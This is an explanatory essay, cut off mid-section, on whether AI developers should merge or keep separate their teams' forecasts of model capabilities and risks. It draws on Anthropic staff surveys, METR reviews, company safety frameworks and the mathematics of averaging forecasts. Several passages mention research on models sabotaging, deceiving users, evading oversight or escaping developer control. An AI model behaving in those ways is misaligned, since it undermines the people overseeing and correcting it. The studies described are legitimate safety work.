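# Should AI labs merge their teams' forecasts into one company view or keep them separate?

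## What AI labs forecast and what it means to merge the forecasts

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to plan for models that do not exist yet, so their staff forecast what those models will be able to do and what harm they might cause. Several teams inside a company make these forecasts, and they may disagree. The company can merge the forecasts into a house view, a single forecast or risk judgment that it treats as its own. It can also keep them separate, or adopt one number and keep the others on file. The choice affects how accurate the company's expectations are and whether its leaders hear of a danger that only one team has noticed.

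### What a developer has to predict

Much of this forecasting serves written safety policies. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The policies commonly include capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will reassess risk or add safeguards. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for companies' promises to take a certain step if a model reaches a threshold. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits until a model has reached the threshold to start on them may not have them ready in time.

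Developers therefore need to predict when a capability will arrive. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts produced with other companies, so the code allows but does not require merging forecasts, even across companies.

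Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a forecast part of its threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in an ordinary year, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. Because an expectation can be enough to meet the threshold, it matters a good deal whose expectation the company adopts.

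A nearer-term question is whether the next model will cross a threshold. Even once the model exists, testing does not fully answer this, because testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "probably has", and one team might use it when they think there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability, while another would want 40%. Teams need to be answering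 the same question before their forecasts can be compared.

Third, labs forecast how likely a serious incident is. Signatories of the European Commission's code estimate the probability and severity of harm, using anything from a single word such as "moderate" to numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros. The systemic risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over a model, but is still at an early stage with harmful manipulation. These forecasts are the hardest to check because the events are rare. Verbal ratings add another difficulty, because two teams can both write "moderate" with quite different probabilities in mind.

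### Why teams see different evidence

Different teams in a company have different evidence for such forecasts. A training team knows how much computing power the next model will use and sees its early versions first. An evaluation team knows the test scores and how much work it took to get them. Safety researchers study whether models deceive users or evade oversight, while security staff watch for intrusions and see how well access controls work. A policy team hears from governments and outside experts. OpenAI lists model evaluations, literature reviews, market analyses, expert consultations, monitoring after release and incident investigations among the sources for its risk assessments, and one team probably couldn't produce all of that.

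Some of the separation is deliberate, because companies restrict sensitive information to fewer staff. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee knows more than half of what a company's chief executive knows but a well-connected outside researcher does not. Even so, there could be a good deal that an ordinary employee never sees.

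Wider access would not remove all error. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies. Such errors reflect a shared bias, in which most or all forecasters err in the same direction, so comparing forecasts inside the company would not have exposed the mistake.

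Teams can also read the same evidence differently because they have different responsibilities. A team responsible for shipping a model has reasons to see a worrying test result as fixable. One way to satisfy the European Commission's code is to have risk monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. This in effect adds a second judge with different incentives.

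### Three meanings of "centralizing"

People who propose to centralize a company's forecasts may mean any of three things. They may want to share information, so that other teams can see the evaluation team's results and the security team's logs. They may want to merge judgments, turning several team forecasts into one probability. Or they may want a single person or body to decide what the company will do, for instance whether to release a model.

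A company can do any of these without the others. It can show every team the same test results and still ask each for its own forecast. An analyst can average five teams' forecasts even if no team has seen another's evidence. A chief executive can read five conflicting memos and delay a release without settling on a probability. Anthropic divides the work on its risk reports in roughly this way. Subject experts draft the report, other staff criticise it, two officials rule on it, and the board receives both the criticism and the ruling.

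Of the three, the single decision is the hardest to avoid. A company may release a model in stages or to selected customers, but it must have one policy at any moment. The open question is how much teams should share and merge their forecasts before the decision, and the reasons for sharing differ from the reasons for merging.

The European Commission's code gives a good reason to share information, or at least to record it. Information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time the company becomes aware of the incident. A common record would help with both problems, and nobody would have to agree on a probability. But sharing also makes forecasters less independent, so their errors are more likely to be related. For example, if five teams rely on the same faulty test, all five will be wrong together.

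Merging the teams' forecasts produces a single probability that is easy to act on and easy to check later, but it doesn't show how far apart the teams were or why.

### Four arrangements

The ways of getting from team forecasts to a company judgment fall into four broad arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the teams do | What the company has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, unmerged | Each team forecasts and keeps its own number | Several numbers, each with its reasons |
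| Separate forecasts, combined by formula | Each team forecasts alone, and an analyst applies a formula such as an average | One number, which may match no team's opinion |
| Consensus by discussion | The teams argue until they agree | One number and one set of reasons |
| One official's ruling after consultation | The teams advise, and an official settles the forecast | One number, with the official's reasons |

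An aggregation rule is a formula that combines several forecasts into one. Its result doesn't depend on how forcefully each team would have argued for its forecast. In a discussion, a team with unusual evidence can explain it, but rank and confidence can count as much as the evidence. If one official decides after hearing every team, that official may give a well-argued outlier great weight or none, so the result depends more on who decides than it does with the other two methods.

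A lab that keeps its forecasts separate leaves the work of merging them to whoever reads them. An executive who receives five numbers will probably form an overall impression and act on it, which in effect merges the forecasts without any record of how it was done.

A company can also adopt a consensus while keeping a recorded dissent, which is a minority judgment written down with its reasons beside the official one. The Delphi procedure is somewhere between a formula and a discussion, because experts forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

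### Squared error and calibration

Comparing the arrangements requires a measure of how good a forecast was. A common one is squared error, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the average over many forecasts is the Brier score. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event happens, a 5% forecast scores about 0.90, ten times the score of the 70% forecast.

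The measure also rewards honesty. If the real chance of an event is *q* and a team states *p*, the squared error it can expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term is due to chance, which no forecaster can remove. The first term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a team that wants a low score does best to state the probability it believes.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Well-calibrated forecasts can still give a decision-maker very little information. Suppose a company develops ten models and two of them cross some threshold. One team gave every model a 20% chance of crossing. It is perfectly calibrated, since one in five did cross, and its average squared error is 0.16. A second team gave 50% to four of the models, including the two that crossed, and 0% to the other six. It is also perfectly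 calibrated, but its average squared error is only 0.10 because it narrowed down which models might cross.

Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and a developer with a handful of thresholds and a few major models a year accumulates them slowly. The European Commission's code asks companies to allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments when setting that margin. Companies can do this only if they have kept their old forecasts. A company that kept only its merged forecasts could check how accurate those were, but not which teams had forecast accurately.

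### Accuracy and early notice

A company wants its forecasters to provide an accurate central estimate, meaning the single probability that will be closest to events on average, and early warning of unlikely but severe hazards. Squared error measures the accuracy of the central estimate well but is a poor measure of early warning.

Suppose the real chance of a disastrous incident is 3%, and one team forecasts 3% while another forecasts 0%. The second team's expected squared error is only 0.0009 higher than the first's, by the formula above, so ranking teams by squared error would barely penalize it for ruling out the disaster. But if the incident would cost $1 billion and $10 million of safeguards would prevent it, the safeguards are worth buying at any probability above 1%. The company would therefore buy them if it relied on the first team's forecast, but not if it relied on the second's.

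Companies also need warning early enough to act, and some developers have written this into their policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding that it has. In the Astra case, OpenAI paused those internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. A forecast some months ahead gives a company a chance to put those controls in place before it needs them.

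Trying to warn early can also produce false alarms. A team that called every hazard likely would never miss one, but its forecasts would be very poorly calibrated and its colleagues might stop paying attention. To allow for premature alarms, Google may move an alert threshold if a model triggers the alert but turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable.

### Five teams, one threshold

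Suppose a company is preparing its next model, and its safety policy sets a threshold for cyber capability. Five teams agree on what would count as crossing the threshold, and then each team estimates the chance that the model will cross it within a year.

| Team | Forecast | Squared error if the model crosses | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Training | 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 |
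| Safety | 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Evaluation | 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| Security | 70% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |

Three of the teams' forecasts are within ten percentage points of each other, while the security team's is much higher and the policy team's is much lower. Nobody can tell why from the numbers alone. The security team may have watched an early version of the model break into a test system without the other teams hearing about it, or it may have the same evidence as everyone else but tend to expect the worst. The policy team's 5% could be based on something it learned from outside experts, or on earlier warnings that didn't come true.

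The outcome also won't show which team forecasts best. If the model crosses the threshold, the security team will have the lowest error and the policy team the highest. If it doesn't, the ranking will reverse. Either result could easily occur if the real chance were 30%.

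## How AI developers now turn staff judgments into a company assessment

### Official dates and personal ones

Anthropic has publicly stated a company view on when very capable AI will arrive. In March 2025, in recommendations for a national AI plan, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. In a late 2025 post for Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he knew of no other AI company with an official date of this kind.

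Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but complained that it was imprecise. The words "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, while other statements by the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more like a substantial chance of perhaps 25% or more. Greenblatt took 50% as the company's view. His own estimate was about 6%, mainly because trends in the length of software tasks that AI can complete pointed to a later date. A 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt's 6% would have an error of 0.88 if it does and less than 0.01 if it doesn't, so his forecast has the lower expected error if the real chance is below 28%.

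It is too early to judge the forecast. Greenblatt proposed to call it wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously can't do such things as automate virtually all AI research and development. He also sketched a path by which Anthropic's date could come true, so that there would be something to check sooner. On that path, research engineers work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AI can fully automate research engineering by December. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. That sounds slower than Greenblatt's path, though engineers can speed up a good deal before research as a whole does.

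Greenblatt's caution was common among forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated AI progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, so a leader's date could be too early and still be closer than most other forecasts.

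Two founders of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have given separate forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, the news site Digg reported in November 2026. These forecasts concern different events, so both could be right, and averaging their dates would not give a forecast of either event. Legg's term covers an AI agent that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and his suggested test is whether a system trained only on knowledge from 1911 could derive general relativity.

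It is harder to know how many of Anthropic's staff share its official date. Greenblatt warned that most of a company's employees may not share its prediction. *The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reported that 91% of the staff who responded to a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But that is a much weaker prediction than AI outdoing Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. An employee who gave the official date a 5% chance could easily be among the 91%.

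### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to help decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In early 2026, its policy set one threshold at AI that could do all the work of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had automated tests for showing that a model fell short of this threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of them. The decision therefore rested primarily on an internal survey, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the public document describing its capabilities and tests.

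Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming improvements in tooling and in scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This one included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that this choice had a drawback, since people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well.

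Eleven of the 16 thought replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views, but not the other 11. It concluded that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card then reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

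The survey was one input to a longer procedure. Anthropic's biology, cyber and "Takeoff Intel" teams tested the model and summarized their findings. The Alignment Stress Testing team, whose job is to find weaknesses in such arguments, criticized the resulting report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, then ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold.

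The rest of the system card expresses less confidence than a count of zero suggests. It describes the case as more tenuous than for any previous model and gives a high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also reports that some respondents felt the model could already do the job with powerful enough scaffolding. Their view is consistent with the count of zero only if they expected that scaffolding to take more than three months to build.

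Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to the standard required for models that cross the threshold. It had promised to do this for every frontier model more capable than its previous one, Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective assessments of capability. The company could therefore take one of the main precautions without first deciding whose forecast was right.

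### What METR found wrong with the survey

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the report's argument about automated research. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises how Anthropic asked the questions and handled the answers.

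Anthropic had gone back only to the employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Checking only some answers can also bias the count without any pressure. Suppose one in five answers of each kind was a mistake. Checking everybody would turn about one of the five worried answers into a reassuring one and about two of the 11 reassuring answers into worried ones, leaving six worried answers. Checking only the five worried employees would leave four.

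METR rated the selective follow-up a minor problem. It had no reason to expect that the conversations had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of what was said.

METR considered the answer scale a more serious problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49%. If "likely" covers everything from 50% to 100% and "already possible" means 100%, the average of the 16 original answers could have been anything from 22% to 66%. Even if all 16 had moved to the lowest option after the follow-up, the average could still have been anything up to 50%. A company might want different safeguards at 2% than at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting staff write in any percentage.

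The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on whether to rule the stricter safety level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but that the wording could lead people to understate what the model could do. It recommended more neutral wording and a larger sample.

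One of the five employees never directly answered the question during the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among the 16 who did not believe the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report and dropped the objection from an updated version of the review, but it published both versions and recommended that people read the original.

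Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfectly worded survey. First, its randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people are well calibrated about AI's effects on their own work. Second, it doubted that ruling out full automation was enough. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people chose the overall direction, even though staff would be right to say that the model could not replace a researcher.

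METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. METR would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report, so its agreement provides little support for the survey.

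Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto or remove any text, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the fourfold estimate

By April 2026 Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a survey of 18 Anthropic staff. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought there was a 50% chance that the model would qualify after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had before, but held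 none this time.

Readers could therefore see the unrevised answers and the company's reasons for doubting them. About 28% of this group thought replacement had happened or had an even chance of happening soon, compared with 31% of the first answers about Opus 4.6. The questions and samples may have differed, but one would expect a much more capable model to draw more worried answers. It didn't, which suggests that small staff surveys don't track capability closely.

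Anthropic's policy had since changed, and the survey no longer matched the threshold. The new threshold requires either models that could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The Responsible Scaling Officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to substituting for those staff. This judgment drew on conversations with employees and observations of research work, and Anthropic acknowledged that its basis was difficult to explain to others. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any prior model.

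An official who talks to many colleagues can consider things that a survey leaves out, such as who has used the model on the hardest problems. But outsiders can't check how much weight the official gave to the five answers from worried staff. If the ruling is wrong, the company may not be able to tell whether the staff misjudged the model or the official misinterpreted their views.

Anthropic also had to explain why Mythos Preview was above the trend of its earlier models. On its index of many benchmarks, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the trend. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. In the first weeks, some staff had claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution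 was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. The company admitted that its focus on positive claims introduced some selection bias. As with the Opus 4.6 survey, such checking could lower the estimate of the model's contribution but could hardly raise it.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI help. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. The company took this result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience, but did not think AI progress had doubled. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so it does not speed up as much as the researchers do. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress by raising staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

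This led to a dispute about what the staff had estimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a fourfold gain could mean several things:

- The model is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI.
- It is as useful as a workforce four times as large without AI, which would help much less.
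- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although some of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it cheap.

The post's author considered a fourfold gain very unlikely on the first definition and guessed about 1.55. The author also used a simple model to estimate how such a gain would affect AI progress. If *L* is how much faster employees work, and the computing power available for experiments stays the same, then

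speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓.

The first term stands for better algorithms, which supply about two thirds of progress in this model. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster employees do not affect. With *L* = 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, and its speed doubles at about *L* = 5.3. With the author's own guess of *L* = 1.55, progress is only about 1.18 times as fast.

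The result depends heavily on the exponent, which the author is unsure of. At 0.3, a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, while at 0.7 it makes progress 2.1 times as fast, which would meet the doubling part of Anthropic's threshold. The company and its critic therefore disagree about both how productive the staff are and how to convert productivity into progress. A better survey would help only with the disagreement about productivity.

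The post's author also asked whose view the fourfold figure was, and wanted Anthropic to state precisely both its institutional view and the separate views of key individuals, such as co-founder Jared Kaplan. The author would rather survey employees who understand the definitions and have thought hard about forecasting than get an unbiased sample. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had instead broadened its sample beyond the heaviest users. Publishing the answers by group would let readers compare those of well-informed employees with everyone else's.

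### Risk reports and their reviews

In 2025, Anthropic first tried a different way of handling disagreement, publishing two reviews of a risk report alongside the report itself. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk very low but not completely negligible. The Alignment Stress Testing team and METR each wrote a review, with access to evidence beyond what was in the report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues revised the report several times in response.

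The reviewers agreed with the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The authors largely agreed with them, though not on every point, and thought more time might have resolved some of the disagreements. They published without waiting for consensus. Readers got one official judgment and two signed opinions on how well the evidence supported it, which is close to a recorded dissent. The reviewers had worked with the authors through several drafts, so their judgments were not independent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued for applying its conclusion to some future models, so a shared mistake could have affected later decisions too.

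METR (2026) kept a similar record for the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It reviewed a February version and a revised March version, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. Outsiders can therefore see which objections METR dropped because the company changed its report.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made Risk Reports a regular requirement in February 2026. The current version, from July 2026, requires each report to explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the company's safeguards combine into an overall level of risk. The report should also give the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

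For models that cross the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to have its reports reviewed by at least one outside party, which must be "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. Collecting the logs would centralize information without merging anyone's forecasts.

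Anthropic's second Risk Report appeared in August 2026 and covers February to July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that it had overlooked a gap in its automated filters for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the company was less confident in it because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Staff were also heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better at many internal tasks.

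Ratings in words can hide changes over time as well as differences between teams. A company whose estimate doubled from 2% to 4% could leave its rating at "low". Anthropic mentioned its falling confidence, but readers cannot tell from a phrase such as "less confident" whether the probability of a catastrophe rose slightly or a lot.

Outside review of the August report was optional. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an external review but did not. He also complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections in the report without changing the report's conclusions.

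In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reads these reports and recommends what to do. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

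The company's leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms and decide whether to renew them. A member who often disagreed with the leaders would depend on them for reappointment, though that doesn't show that anyone has held back their views.

OpenAI keeps a record of the reports the group receives, the decisions it makes and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive material. The framework does not require the group to record each member's estimate, and it does not provide for publishing a dissent. OpenAI could therefore have reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capability whether its experts broadly agreed or were widely split.

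Google DeepMind leaves more of these decisions to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, senior governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework's examples of these bodies are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a critical capability level, one of these bodies must also approve the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release.

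The framework does not specify how a council should combine its members' judgments. A council might vote, talk until everyone agrees or defer to its chair, and the same opinions could lead to a different result under each method. The framework also does not require councils to record or publish a minority view.

| Company | Who drafts or advises | Who decides | What the public can see of disagreement |
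|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subject experts draft, and other staff criticise | Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the chief executive | Survey counts and some full reviews |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate, subject to the board | Nothing that the framework requires |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who test models and prepare safety cases | Governance councils | Nothing that the framework requires |

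Anthropic appears often in published criticism partly because it has disclosed more for critics to examine. METR could object to how Anthropic handled five staff answers only because the company had disclosed that there were five. A company that published only its conclusion could have treated its staff's answers the same way, or worse, without outsiders finding out.

An outside organization can also apply one method to several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would escape their control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's judgment can be compared with each company's own, though METR still relied partly on the companies for evidence.

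### What European and Californian rules require

Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code agree to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to estimate dates. Signatories put their estimates in a safety framework that they give to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce risk, so the public may never see the dates.

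Under the code, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk. One sign of a healthy culture suggested in the code is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. But the code does not prescribe how to combine several teams' estimates into one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk, how they use outside assessors and how they govern the process internally. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. The law does not require them to forecast when a capability will arrive. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is nearly the same as the one in OpenAI's governance framework, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

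SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies therefore have a legal reason to be careful when they summarize what their experts believe, but neither SB 53 nor the European code requires them to disclose each team's forecast.

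## Why averaging separate forecasts reduces error, and when it does not

A company with five team forecasts can easily average them, and the average will usually be more accurate than a typical team's forecast. The size of the gain depends on how far apart the forecasts are and whether the teams tend to make the same mistakes.

### The diversity identity

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby worked out how much averaging reduces error for groups of neural networks. Their result holds for any set of numerical forecasts, and the social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

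Let *pᵢ* be the forecast of team *i*, *m* the average of all the teams' forecasts, and *y* the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Each team's error is the sum of its distance from the average and the average's distance from the outcome:

*pᵢ* − *y* = (*pᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*).

The square of the right-hand side is (*pᵢ* − *m*)² + (*m* − *y*)² + 2(*pᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *y*). Averaging over all the teams removes the last term, because the distances above and below *m* cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

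(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)².

In words, the squared error of the average forecast equals the teams' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts.

The five teams in the earlier example forecast 5%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 70%, which average 30%. Their distances from the average are 25, 10, 5, 0 and 40 percentage points. Writing these distances as decimals, squaring them and taking the mean gives a spread of 0.047.

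| | If the model crosses the threshold | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the five teams | 0.537 | 0.137 |
| Spread of their forecasts | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Squared error of the average forecast | 0.490 | 0.090 |

The spread is never negative, so the average forecast's squared error cannot exceed the teams' average squared error. If the company instead adopted the forecast of a randomly chosen team, its expected squared error would be 0.047 higher, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

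The average can still do worse than the best team. On a single yes-or-no question it always does unless all the teams agree, because whatever happens, at least one team's forecast will be closer to the outcome than the average is. Here the security team beats the average if the model crosses, and the policy, training and safety teams beat it if the model doesn't. The average has a better chance of beating the best team over many questions, when different teams are closer on different ones. Suppose one team gives two events 80% and 40%, another gives them 40% and 80%, and both events happen. Each team has an average squared error of 0.20. Averaging their forecasts gives 60% for both events, which lowers the error to 0.16.

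More disagreement can make the average forecast less accurate. The two terms in the identity, the spread and the teams' average error, depend on the same forecasts, so a change in one generally changes the other. If the security team raised its forecast from 70% to 95%, the spread would double to 0.097 and the average forecast would rise to 35%. If the model then failed to cross the threshold, the squared error of the average would be 0.123 instead of 0.090. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the spread more than triples and the squared error of the average becomes over forty times larger.

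The same paper criticises a lecture in which Page attributed the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong. A crowd whose members disagree widely can also be badly wrong if most of their estimates are much too high or much too low. Page was more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warned against choosing a group just because its members differ the most.

A company can calculate the spread of its teams' forecasts before it knows the outcome, so it can use the spread to decide what to investigate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on one new example at a time. Each time, they chose, from 800 random candidates, the example on which the networks disagreed most. The networks learned significantly better this way than from examples chosen at random. A lab could likewise run its next tests on the questions its teams disagree about most, if it has kept their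 forecasts separate.

Agreement among forecasters is less informative than disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members of a strongly biased group will disagree little, so their average will be about as wrong as they are.

### How many independent forecasters five teams are worth

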